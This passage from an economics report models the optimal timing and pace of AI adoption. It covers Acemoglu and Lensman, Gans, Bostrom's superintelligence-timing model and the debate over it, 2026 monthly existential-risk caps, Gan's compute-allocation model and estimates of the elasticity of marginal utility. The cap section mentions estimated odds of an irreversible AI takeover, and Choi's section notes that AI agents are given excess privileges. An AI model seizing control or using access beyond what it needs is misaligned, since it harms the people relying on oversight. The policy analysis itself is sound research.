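With faster growth, the first sectors adopt in year 9 instead of year 18, because the new technology pulls ahead sooner. After about 22 years, the higher damages outweigh this advantage, and full adoption takes 59 years instead of 43.

This reversal depends heavily on the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman choose 4 percent to match a typical interest rate, which is barely above the faster growth rate. At a 6 percent discount rate, with everything else unchanged, full adoption takes 31 years with slow growth and 24 with fast growth. Faster growth still raises the expected loss at any given level of technology and belief, but the wider output gap now outweighs that effect. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, since otherwise the sums are infinite. At a 4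 percent discount rate, it can't be used for the 10 or 30 percent growth that other models of AI consider.

### Growth without learning

Learning and growth slow adoption separately in this model. Even if society learned nothing and μ stayed at 20 percent forever, faster growth would reduce adoption in the long run. Adoption would level off at 70 percent of sectors if the new technology grew by 2.6 percent, and at 10 percent if it grew by 3.8 percent. Learning eventually makes the technology acceptable in the most harmful sectors.

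Both effects require irreversibility. If every sector could switch back after a disaster, p would be zero, and the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one.

### When growth speeds adoption up instead

The abstract of the working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), gives only one condition for faster growth to slow adoption, which is that damages be proportional to the technology's productivity. The journal version adds that the damages must be large. If a sector's damage is smaller than its output, the sector still produces something of value after a disaster, and that value grows with the technology, so faster growth favours earlier adoption.

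Faster growth also favours adoption if damages are fixed. In the example above, suppose the damage stays at 4.5 a year for ever instead of growing with output. The new technology eventually produces enough to outweigh the damage, and does so sooner if growth is faster. The expected loss is then about 0.10 a year with 2.6 percent growth and 0.07 with 3.8 percent, so the sector should adopt in both cases. Acemoglu and Lensman show that this holds generally for fixed damages, but argue that many of the feared harms from AI would grow with its capabilities. That is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation, though defences may improve too.

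Extinction is a different kind of loss, because it can't get worse as the technology improves. In Growiec and Prettner's calculations, faster growth raises the extinction risk that society should tolerate. Their planner must accept or reject AI permanently, so faster growth increases the reward for accepting it. If a planner can wait for the risk to fall, faster growth also makes it more valuable to survive until AI is safe. This second effect is weaker when η is above 1, because utility then has a ceiling.

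Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the old technology is perfectly safe, an assumption Trammell and Aschenbrenner reject. If the old technology carries state risk that the new one would help control, each year of waiting adds risk that the adoption condition leaves out.

### What diminishing marginal utility would change

People in the model are risk neutral. Their utility is linear in consumption (η is zero), so an extra unit of output is worth the same however rich they are. The case for delay therefore doesn't rely on diminishing marginal utility. Acemoglu and Lensman call risk neutrality a simplification and leave other values of η to future work.

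The following extension is not in their paper. Suppose the sector in the example is too small to affect total consumption, which grows at gₙ because most of the economy already uses the new technology. By the Ramsey rule, the planner should then discount future losses at ρ + ηgₙ instead of ρ. The divisor for damages changes from ρ − gₙ to

ρ + (η − 1)gₙ

Van der Ploeg applies this rate to climate damage, and here too faster growth reduces the weight of the damages only if η is above 1. With ρ kept at 4 percent, the table gives the sector's expected yearly loss, which must be below 0.5 for adoption to be worthwhile.

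| η | 2.6% growth | 3.8% growth | 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 1.94 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | infinite |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

With an η above 1, growth is no longer a reason to wait in this example. Growth makes the future damage larger, but it also makes the people who suffer it so much richer that they lose less welfare. A lower ρ increases the losses without changing this pattern. At a ρ of 1 percent and an η of 1.5, the expected loss is 0.21 with 2.6 percent growth and 0.16 with 3.8 percent.

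The argument fails if the disaster makes everyone poor. If it permanently cut consumption by 90 percent, each unit of lost output would matter about 32 times as much with an η of 1.5, and 100 times as much with an η of 2. At 3.8 percent growth and an η of 1.5, the expected loss would rise from 0.08 to about 2.5, so the sector should wait. A high η therefore favours early adoption if the harm would stay local, but caution if it would be widespread.

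Taken literally, the model implies that damages always become widespread, because losses in the locked-in sectors grow at gₙ while the sectors that return to the old technology grow only at gₒ. In the paper's example with 3.8 percent growth, a disaster in year 40 would reduce total net output to zero a little over eighty years later. With linear utility, the model continues with negative output. With an η of 1 or more, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so no amount of adoption would be worth the risk. Any realistic version with diminishing marginal utility therefore needs a limit on damages, and that limit largely determines whether growth favours adoption or delay.

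### Replies and later models

The economist Joshua Gans disputes the assumption that society learns about harms just by waiting. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024; journal version Gans 2025) assumes instead that harms come to light only when people use the technology. In its two-period model, wider use in the first period makes it more likely that any harm shows up before the second.

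Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, has a 35 percent chance of doing damage of 3, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. One period of full use has an expected value of −0.05, so without learning nobody should adopt it. But full use also reveals whether the AI is harmful. If society can then withdraw it, the total expected value is 0.54, and immediate adoption is best. If society can't withdraw it, the expected value is about −0.10 for full use and about 0.09 for starting with half the economy. Irreversibility therefore still limits adoption, but it doesn't justify a complete delay.

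This undermines the case for waiting in order to learn, at least for harms that people can observe and correct, such as job losses or misinformation. It does not overturn the growth result, because Gans's model holds benefits and damages constant over time. Learning by use is also a poor strategy for a catastrophe that nobody would survive.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow society to learn both by waiting and by using the technology. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a company may scale up in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. This policy gives the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how much it cares about harm to others. With a finite number of technology levels, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. Their model supports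 gradual adoption, but they do not test whether the cap should be tighter for a faster-growing technology.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model also needs some limit of this kind, because companies bear only part of the damage they cause. In an example where a company's own loss is the square root of the damage to society, full adoption takes about 30 years with slow growth and 40 with fast growth, instead of the optimal 43 and 59. A tax on each sector could correct this. It would fall over time as people became more confident that the technology was safe, but more slowly when damages were growing fast. The economics blog Marginal Revolution responded in 2023 that such a policy could backfire if rival nations with weaker safety procedures kept developing the technology, or if regulation pushed development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor.

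Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, also links capability to damage, using a model of a single company. Choi assumes that companies give more capable AI systems wider access to their data and more authority to act, so a security breach does more harm. In an example based on Choi's profit function, with high breach losses, doubling capability from 1 to 2 cuts the most profitable level of deployment from 4 to 3.3, even after the company adjusts its security spending. That level returns to 4 only when capability reaches 9.

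The effect disappears if the company can limit what the AI has access to, because a more capable system then does no more damage in a breach. With such limits, deployment in the example would rise with every improvement. Many companies don't impose them. Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey which found that 74 percent of organisations give AI agents more privileges than they need. The survey doesn't show that more capable agents get more privileges, so Choi treats that link as an assumption about poorly governed companies, not a general fact about AI.

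## Bostrom's model: benefits counted in years of life

Acemoglu and Lensman's model measures gains and losses in output. But most people alive today will die within decades, and more time may be the most valuable thing AI could give them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) therefore counts the benefits of AI mainly in years of life. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery on a patient with a fatal disease. Not building it is dangerous too, because about 170,000 people die every day.

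Bostrom takes a *person-affecting* standpoint, which means he counts only what happens to people who already exist. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work and adds that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

### Forty years or 1,400

Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could stop ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07 percent a year. People would still die of accidents and other causes, but only after 1,400 years on average. If a launch kills everyone with probability p, it raises life expectancy when

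(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below 97.1 percent. The cutoff depends mostly on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the cutoff would be 33 percent.

Bostrom also allows for improvements in the quality of life by counting *quality-adjusted life-years*, in which a better year counts for more. If each year after the launch is twice as good as a year today, the two cutoffs rise to 98.6 and 66.7 percent.

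In a footnote, Bostrom says that p can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The rule would then approve a launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people, because giving the other 3 percent 1,400 years each averages 42 years per person across the whole population. Many people who might accept the gamble would reject this trade, although the arithmetic is the same. The cutoff is therefore easier to defend as advice to a single patient than as a rule for a society.

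### What a delay costs

So far the choice has been between launching now and never launching. Bostrom next lets society pick the launch date. In his model, waiting makes the launch safer because safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year. But people have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5 percent of them die during each year of waiting and miss the benefits.

Suppose a launch today carries a 20 percent risk, and the risk falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it to 18 percent, which saves 2 people in 100. In the same year 2.5 people in 100 die, and four fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the delay also loses 2 in 100. The gain and the loss are about equal, and the best delay is only eight months.

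In general, society should wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

where m₀ is today's death rate (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and s is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the formula gives 18.6 percent. From a starting risk of 50 percent, that takes 9.4 years. If the risk falls by 50 percent a year, society should wait for a much lower risk, 3.4 percent, but it reaches that in 3.9 years. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, society should launch at once, because people would die faster than the launch became safer.

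These risks are far above the 1 percent that the government in the running example will tolerate. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the government would have to wait 28 years to reach that limit. By then, about half of the people alive today would have died. The average life expectancy of everyone alive today would be 37 percent lower than with the eight-month delay.

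Deaths during a delay also raise the break-even growth rate for extra years of life, which was about 0.7 percent a year with a pure discount rate of 1 percent. If only people alive today count, the group that can benefit shrinks by 2.5 percent a year, so the gain for each survivor has to grow by about 3.2 percent a year. This reason for front-loading doesn't depend on η, but it applies only if we ignore people not yet born, who would otherwise replace the dead among the beneficiaries.

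Assuming a constant rate of safety progress is a simplification. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers can study a finished system, followed by diminishing returns. In that case, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely, which the paper sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

### Discounting can move the date either way

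With a pure discount rate of 3 percent, a person's remaining 40 years are worth about 18 undiscounted years, and the 1,400 years are worth only about 33. A successful launch then makes the future 1.8 times as valuable instead of 35 times. If the risk never falls, the highest acceptable risk drops from 97 percent to 44 percent. If the risk does fall, the smaller gain makes it worth waiting longer.

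This changes if life after the launch is also better. Impatient people then have a reason to launch sooner, because they dislike postponing the improvement. The table shows the best delay when a launch today carries a 50 percent risk and the risk falls by 10 percent a year. Most of the figures are Bostrom's, and the rest come from his formula.

| Pure discount rate | Life as good as today | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
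|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 9.1 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years | 2.4 years |

Impatience delays the launch in the first column and brings it forward in the other two. Two people with the same discount rate can therefore disagree about whether impatience favours an earlier launch, depending on how good they expect life with superintelligence to be.

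### Why a better life soon stops mattering

At a discount rate of 3 percent, making life twice as good cuts the delay by 4.6 years. Making it ten times as good cuts a further 2.6 years, and making it infinitely good would cut only about half a year more, leaving a delay of 3.6 years. Bostrom shows that even an unlimited improvement justifies an immediate launch only if the risk is below

(m₀ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ + s)

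which is 34 percent in this example.

A failed launch destroys the same future that a delay postpones, so both losses grow in proportion as that future becomes more valuable. Once life after the launch is so good that the years before it hardly count, only the chance of living to see it matters. Society should then weigh the risk of dying while waiting against the risk of a failed launch, and further improvements in quality of life don't change that comparison.

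Unlimited wealth also has a limited effect in Jones's models, but that is because they cap utility, whereas Bostrom's model does not cap quality of life.

### Diminishing value of extra years

The calculations so far treat 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as 40. Most people probably don't see it that way. Bostrom remarks that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. To allow for this, he applies the CRRA formula to lifespan:

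u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here x is a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted life-years, and γ measures how quickly additional years lose value.

Bostrom takes γ from health economics. Studies of how people value length of life typically find that the value is proportional to the number of years raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. In his main case he uses a power of 0.74, so γ is 0.26. A lifespan twice as long is then 1.67 times as valuable.

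The next table shows the effect on launch dates if life becomes twice as good, the discount rate is 3 percent and the risk falls by 10 percent a year.

| Risk of launching today | Delay if γ = 0 | Delay if γ = 0.26 | Risk at launch if γ = 0 | Risk at launch if γ = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 1.1 years | 20% | 17.9% |
| 50% | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 24.7% | 20.6% |
| 80% | 11.1 years | 12.5 years | 24.7% | 21.4% |

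The delays lengthen by one to two years, and society still accepts a risk of about one in five. Raising γ to 0.35, the top of Bostrom's range, extends the delay in the middle row to only 9.0 years. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the results.

That conclusion holds for his range of γ but fails for higher values. The following calculation is not in his paper. It applies the formula to the first choice, between 40 years for certain and a gamble on 1,400, without discounting or better quality. Launching is then worthwhile if the risk is below

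1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ)

The table also shows how many years a winner would have to receive for someone with 40 years left to accept a coin flip in which losing means immediate death. The last column gives the same figure for a 33-year-old who applies the formula to the whole lifespan, including years already lived.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk | Years needed to accept the coin flip | Highest acceptable risk, counting years already lived |
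|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 80 | 97% |
| 0.26 | 93% | 102 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 160 | 91% |
| 0.75 | 59% | 640 | 86% |
| 0.9 | 30% | about 41,000 | 82% |

A γ of 0.26 implies that someone with 40 years left would accept an even chance of dying today if they would have 102 years left on surviving. Many people would refuse, which suggests that their γ for gambles of this size is higher. A γ of 0.9 seems too high, since it implies that even 40,000 years wouldn't be enough.

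The low cutoffs in the second column are partly a product of the formula. As γ approaches 1, the utility of having no years left falls toward minus infinity, and at 1 no risk of immediate death is acceptable. But people do accept small risks of death, such as when they cross a road. Counting the years already lived removes the problem and raises the cutoff at a γ of 0.9 from 30 to 82 percent. Neither way of counting is supported by evidence for lifespans of many centuries, because nobody has ever had to choose between such lifespans.

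An extreme version of diminishing value holds that a life is complete at about seventy and that later years add little. Bostrom agrees that this would make the best launch date significantly later, but he rejects the view, arguing that old age seems unappealing mainly because of illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show how much they would risk for another thousand years.

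### How this differs from η

Bostrom's γ applies to years of life, while η applies to consumption. Someone can value extra consumption very little and still want a second century of life as much as the first. Jones's planner with an η of 2, for example, has a γ of zero because every additional year counts in full. An estimate of η therefore can't be used as an estimate of γ, or vice versa.

η and γ also affect timing differently. A high η favours using a fixed allowance early because people will be richer later. γ gives no similar reason to act early, since waiting doesn't give people more years of life. A higher γ only makes the gain worth less relative to the life people already have, so it favours waiting for a lower risk.

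Bostrom's model leaves out consumption and therefore η, but η limits how much wealth can improve the quality of life. In Jones's calibration with an η of 2, unlimited wealth makes a year of life a sixth better. If that were the whole improvement, the best delay for a 50 percent risk in the example with 3 percent discounting would be 9.8 years instead of 6.7. If η is above about 1.17, wealth alone can't make a year twice as good. The rest of a doubling would have to come from things such as restored health, or from new goods that raise the limit.

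### The debate about the paper

When Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* appeared online, many readers objected that it considers only people alive today. One critic argued that any earlier generation that reasoned this way would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have gone extinct long ago.

Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers should work out what each part implies, as his earlier papers did for future generations. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. The critic agreed that governments care less about future people, but pointed out that this is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

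The difference greatly affects the launch date. Another commenter suggested assuming that people would sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. In the earlier example, where a launch today carries a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, this assumption lengthens the delay from eight months to almost eleven years and lowers the risk at launch from 18.6 to about 6 percent. A modest concern for the future therefore changes the launch date far more than raising γ from zero to 0.26 does.

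Other critics said that, besides a long and pleasant life for themselves, people want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and they want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and the paper suggests that these roughly cancel. He said that the wish for the world to continue belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk, and that AI could help people understand their world better than they do now.

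In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds this inadequate because the cancelling argument covers only people alive now and leaves out anyone's concern for later generations. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000, and thinks a launch should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's people. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. In reply to a similar complaint online, Bostrom said that one can analyse the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't settle whether anyone would be entitled to act on the result.

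There is little evidence about what people want. A commenter defending the paper cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. This weakens the claim that nearly everyone values humanity's survival above all else, but it doesn't show that people would risk extinction for longer lives, which is the trade in Bostrom's model.

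Some readers also objected that superintelligence is not the only way to live longer. Bostrom examines what would happen if ordinary medicine extended lives first. In one scenario, AGI arrives in five years and a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk. The best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years at today's death rates, but 6.1 years if medicine has by then cut them to those of healthy 20-year-olds. The paper doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so its main results assume there won't be one. In the discussion, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile, but noted that it has been slow so far.

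## Monthly risk ceilings proposed in 2026

The delays Bostrom finds best range from none to more than a decade. The policies that AI companies and forecasters proposed in 2026 cover a shorter period. They would limit the risk in each month of the two or three years in which AI might go from automating software engineering to outperforming experts at nearly everything.

### The 1 percent cap

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a monthly cap on existential risk from AI companies' activities, using 1 percent as an example. Independent assessors with an employee's level of access to each company would estimate the risk from its activities over a coming period, and the government would compare the average of their estimates with the cap.

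The 1 percent comes from a guess about what the United States could achieve alone, not from a judgement about what is tolerable. The project supposes that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to get from fully automating coding to beating top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that the chance of an irreversible AI takeover would be 75 percent. It thinks the cap could reduce this to about 40 percent without letting China overtake. A 40 percent chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or 0.95 percent per company per month for three companies over 18 months. If regulation stretched the period to 30 months, the same total would allow only 0.57 percent. The project concedes that even 1 percent is enormously high in one sense, and contrasts it with the American aviation regulator's limit on catastrophic aircraft failures of one in a billion per flight-hour.

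Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a similar case in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic has since delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, according to the announcement quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime.

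### What a flat cap ignores

A company that takes a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every month for 30 months takes a total risk of about 26 percent (1 − 0.99³⁰). Three such companies would together bring the risk to about 60 percent. The AI Futures Project would set the monthly maximum above the 1 percent average, because it expects the early months to be less dangerous than the later ones. Companies that took the maximum risk every month would exceed these totals.

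A flat cap also permits the same risk each month regardless of the benefit. Suppose a company could release one system in March, worth 1, and two in April, worth 10 and 8, and each release uses up a month's limit. Under the cap, it releases the March system and the better April one, for a benefit of 11. If it could pool the two months' limits, it could skip March and release both April systems, for a benefit of 18 at the same total risk.

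If companies could save up unused risk without limit, one that had saved for thirty months could take a 26 percent risk all at once, and assessors who had underestimated the danger would have no chance to correct themselves. A quarterly limit would allow the better choice in the example without permitting anything that extreme.

Any such limit requires someone to measure the risk. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a later post on the AI Futures Project's blog, argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so assessors would have to rely on judgements that lack a principled basis while companies pressed them to approve. Westover would rather restrict AI research directly, for example by barring companies from doing it with models less than six months old. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via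 Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They estimate that a 15 percent limit from January 2027 would delay a rapid, self-accelerating advance in AI by about a year.

### A lab with three uses for its computers

Gan builds a model around the AI Futures Project's example. A lab divides its computing power among three uses. At full speed, 45 percent goes to serving customers, 50 percent to making its AI more capable and 5 percent to making it safer. Total computing power doubles every six months.

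Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that protects every later model. At the usual 5 percent share, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, including both state risk and transition risk. Gan chose the 8.3 percent figure to reproduce the project's guess that regulation could lower the risk to 40 percent, so it isn't a measurement of what safety research achieves.

The value of the services that customers receive each month is

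√(q × i × K)

where K is the lab's total computing power, i is the share that serves customers, and q is the quality of the AI, which rises tenfold over the 18 months. Because of the square root, customers need four times as much quality-adjusted computing power to get twice the value. At full speed, computing power grows eightfold and quality tenfold, so customers receive 80 times as much as at the start, but its value rises only about ninefold. A small addition at the end is worth about a ninth of what the same addition was worth at the start.

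The square root resembles a utility function with an η of 0.5, but it applies only to AI services and does not depend on how rich the customers are. If it reflects people using AI for the most valuable tasks first, the result is an amount of consumption, which still has to be adjusted for diminishing marginal utility. If it already represents diminishing marginal utility, applying η as well would count that effect twice.

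### Learning first, then repeating the path

Gan limits the hazard to about 1.6 percent per company per month, and the delay in reaching any level of capability to one year. The one-year limit reflects the project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted.

One policy that can satisfy both limits is for the lab to put all its computing power into safety research for the first twelve months. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the full-speed path with 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50 percent. In the version with the most safety research, the other 87.5 percent also goes to safety, and customers receive nothing until month 30.

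The policy keeps the hazard under the ceiling as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. If Gan's assumption holds, the total risk of catastrophe is 2 percent under the policy, compared with 75 percent at full speed. At the 69 percent minimum, the policy's total risk is 8 percent. Under the policy, customers lose all the value of the first two years and 13 percent of the value over five years.

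The table compares this policy with two cheaper versions.

| Policy | Lowest safety productivity at which it keeps the ceiling | Loss of two-year value | Loss of five-year value | Risk at the assumed productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of learning, then all spare computing power to safety | 69% | 100% | 13% | 2% |
| 12 months of learning, then the usual 5% to safety | 108% | 51% | 4.7% | 9% |
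| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% to safety | 100% | about half | 4.1% | 8% |

The cheaper versions work only if safety research is at least about as productive as assumed. If it is less than 57 percent as productive, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

The monthly ceiling alone does not guarantee a low total risk. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. The learning policy has a much lower total risk because its hazard reaches the ceiling only at the very end. Gan notes that a limit on cumulative hazard, which this report calls a risk allowance, would restrict the total directly.

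Gan describes the scenario's numbers as judgements, not estimates. In the model, computing power keeps doubling every six months whatever the rules are, and the danger ends once AI surpasses top experts. The most doubtful assumption is that safety knowledge gained from weaker models protects fully against stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as AI advanced, the first policy in the table would need safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes.

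### Why thirty lost months cost only 13 percent

Customers lose half of the five years but only 13 percent of the value, because the value of AI services grows quickly. In the model, AI quality stays constant once it has surpassed top experts, but computing power quadruples every year, so the value of the services doubles every year. Most of the five-year value therefore comes in the last two years, when customers get the same services as at full speed. Gan discounts future services at 3 percent a year, which has little effect at this growth rate.

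The percentage therefore depends on the period chosen. Extending Gan's formula gives a loss of 62 percent over three years and less than half a percent over ten, if computing power keeps doubling for that long.

The loss from delay also depends on how quickly additional services lose value. The five-year loss would be about 3 percent if value were proportional to quality-adjusted computing power, and about 27 percent if value rose with the fourth root instead of the square root. The loss is larger when additional services lose value quickly because the abundant services of later years make up less for the scarce ones that customers missed.

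Gan doesn't weigh the lower risk against the lost services, but Jones's value of life allows a rough comparison. If each year of life is worth six years of consumption, someone with forty years left would lose the equivalent of 240 years of consumption in a catastrophe. Cutting the risk from 75 to 8 percent is then worth about 160 years of consumption per person. Going without AI services for 30 months would be equivalent to losing two and a half years of consumption, even if those services were worth as much as everything else people consume.

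The case for the policy is weaker if the risk is smaller. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. If the full-speed risk is 5 percent and every hazard is scaled down in proportion, the policy would lower the risk to about 0.3 percent, a gain worth 11 years of consumption. That is still more than the services are likely to be worth. But on Bostrom's figures, about 2.5 people in 100 would die during the year's delay and miss any life-extending medicine that AI might bring. That is roughly half as many people as the policy would save.

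### The break-even condition over thirty months

Waiting is better if the benefit per unit of risk grows faster than ρ + ηg. Over thirty months at ordinary growth, η hardly affects this threshold. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, people are only 5 percent richer at the end of the period. An extra dollar then adds 2 percent less welfare than at the start if η is 0.5, and 10 percent less if η is 2.

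The table shows how much benefit a unit of risk must bring after thirty months, as a multiple of the benefit it brings today, for waiting to break even. The pure discount rate is again 1 percent a year.

| η | Consumption grows 2% a year | 10% a year | 30% a year | Consumption doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.32 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.11 | 1.49 | 3.2 | 14 |
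| 2 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 4.6 | 33 |

In the 2 percent column, whether to wait or act now depends almost entirely on b. If the benefit per unit of risk rises by more than 13 percent in thirty months, waiting is better at every η in the table. If it rises by less than 5 percent, acting now is better at every η. The choice of η matters only if b is between about 0.17 and 0.42 percent a month, and b is unlikely to fall in so narrow a range while AI is changing rapidly.

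Gan's assumed safety productivity is far above that range. If the risk of a given advance falls by 8.3 percent a month, the benefit per unit of risk is 13 times as large after thirty months, even if the advance becomes no more valuable. If safety research is half as productive, the multiple is 3.6. At a twentieth of the assumed productivity, it is about 1.14, which just passes the test when η is 2.

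With faster growth, η matters again. If consumption grows by 10 percent a year, a multiple of 3.6 justifies waiting at every η. At 30 percent growth, it justifies waiting at an η of 1.5 but not 2. If consumption doubles every year, it justifies waiting only at an η of 0.5, and even the multiple of 13 falls just short at an η of 1.5 and far short at 2.

The same thresholds determine when a flat monthly cap is right, because the benefit from the last bit of risk permitted each month should grow at ρ + ηg, which is almost zero at ordinary growth. If safety research is making each advance much less dangerous, a flat cap lets companies take too much of the total risk in the early months, and a cap that starts low and rises would allow more benefit for the same total risk. But the cap could not stay low for long, because a rival that needs only a year to catch up would soon make waiting impossible.

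Consumption can grow explosively during these months only if someone is already supplying powerful AI. Under the learning policy with the 13 percent loss, customers get no powerful AI until month 30, so AI would not make people much richer before then and the 2 percent column applies. The columns with faster growth apply when regulators have allowed most systems and must decide whether to allow one more.

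Even then, the effect depends on AI's share of consumption. On Gan's full-speed path, the value of AI services grows about 18-fold in thirty months. If they start at 1 percent of consumption and everything else stays constant, total consumption rises 17 percent, and an extra dollar still adds 73 percent as much welfare as before at an η of 2. If they start at 10 percent, total consumption grows 2.7-fold, and an extra dollar adds only 14 percent as much welfare as before at an η of 2, but 61 percent at an η of 0.5.

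## Estimates of how fast marginal utility falls

When consumption grows quickly, the best date for using the risk allowance can depend entirely on η. Published estimates of η range from about 0.3 to 10. Much of that spread arises because η represents attitudes to risk, inequality and uneven consumption over time, which researchers measure in different ways.

### Aversion to risk

If marginal utility falls quickly, losing £1,000 hurts more than gaining £1,000 helps, so people turn down fair gambles and buy insurance. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the British Treasury, collects estimates based on such choices. In laboratory lotteries for real money, people behave as if η were between 0.3 and 0.5. British insurance purchases imply about 2.2, and Americans' answers about hypothetical gambles with their lifetime income imply about 4. Some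 studies of car insurance give values above 10, but other research finds that much of this apparent caution comes from people misjudging the odds.

Chetty (2006), in *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion*, estimated η from working hours instead of gambles. When wages rise, people earn more for each extra hour, but they are also richer, so they need the extra money less. In the simplest case, where all income comes from work, if η is 1, the two effects cancel and hours stay the same. If η is 2, people work less. For example, if the burden of an extra hour rises with the square of hours worked, doubling the wage cuts hours by 16 percent.

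The working-paper version, *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, draws on 33 studies of how hours respond to wages and other income. The average estimate of η is about 1. An η above 2 would mean that people cut their hours more sharply after a raise than these studies suggest. This is good evidence against very high values, but it comes from private decisions about work and leisure. Treating it as a measure of risk aversion requires the CRRA assumption that the same utility curve describes choices about work and about risk.

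### Aversion to inequality

Tax schedules are collective decisions about how much to take from rich and poor. Suppose a government sets taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of utility. If a is the average tax rate at some income and m is the marginal rate, then

η = ln(1 − m) / ln(1 − a)

An average tax rate of 20 percent and a marginal rate of 30 percent imply an η of 1.6. A flat tax, with equal average and marginal rates, implies an η of 1.

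Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, applied the equal-sacrifice method to British income tax. They estimated the elasticity at about 1.5 from the recent schedule and 1.57 from schedules between 1949 and 2010. Tax schedules also reflect lobbying, the need for revenue and the fear of discouraging work, so they may not impose equal sacrifice.

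Estimates inferred from foreign aid are much lower, mostly between 0.4 and 0.7. Rich countries give so little to far poorer ones that they seem to count an extra dollar for the poor as only slightly more valuable than one for their own citizens. But a government that cares less about foreigners would also give little, so these figures may reflect national loyalty more than marginal utility.

### Aversion to uneven consumption over time

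Higher interest rates reward households for consuming less now and more later. The more households dislike uneven consumption, the less they respond. In the standard model, an extra percentage point of interest raises the growth rate of consumption by 1/η points. In British national data the response is about 0.63 points, which implies an η of about 1.6.

Other data produce very different estimates. An older study of British household spending implies about 1.3. A meta-analysis of 2,735 estimates from 169 studies implies 2.5 to 3.3 for people who own financial assets, after correcting for the tendency to publish striking results. British homeowners' mortgage choices imply about 10. The method can overstate how much households dislike uneven consumption, since some may not respond to interest rates because they can't borrow or aren't paying attention.

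One American survey asked the same people about both risk and timing. Their answers implied a high η on average in both cases, but a person's attitude to risk was almost unrelated to their attitude to timing. This is the clearest evidence that the single η in the CRRA formula combines separate preferences.

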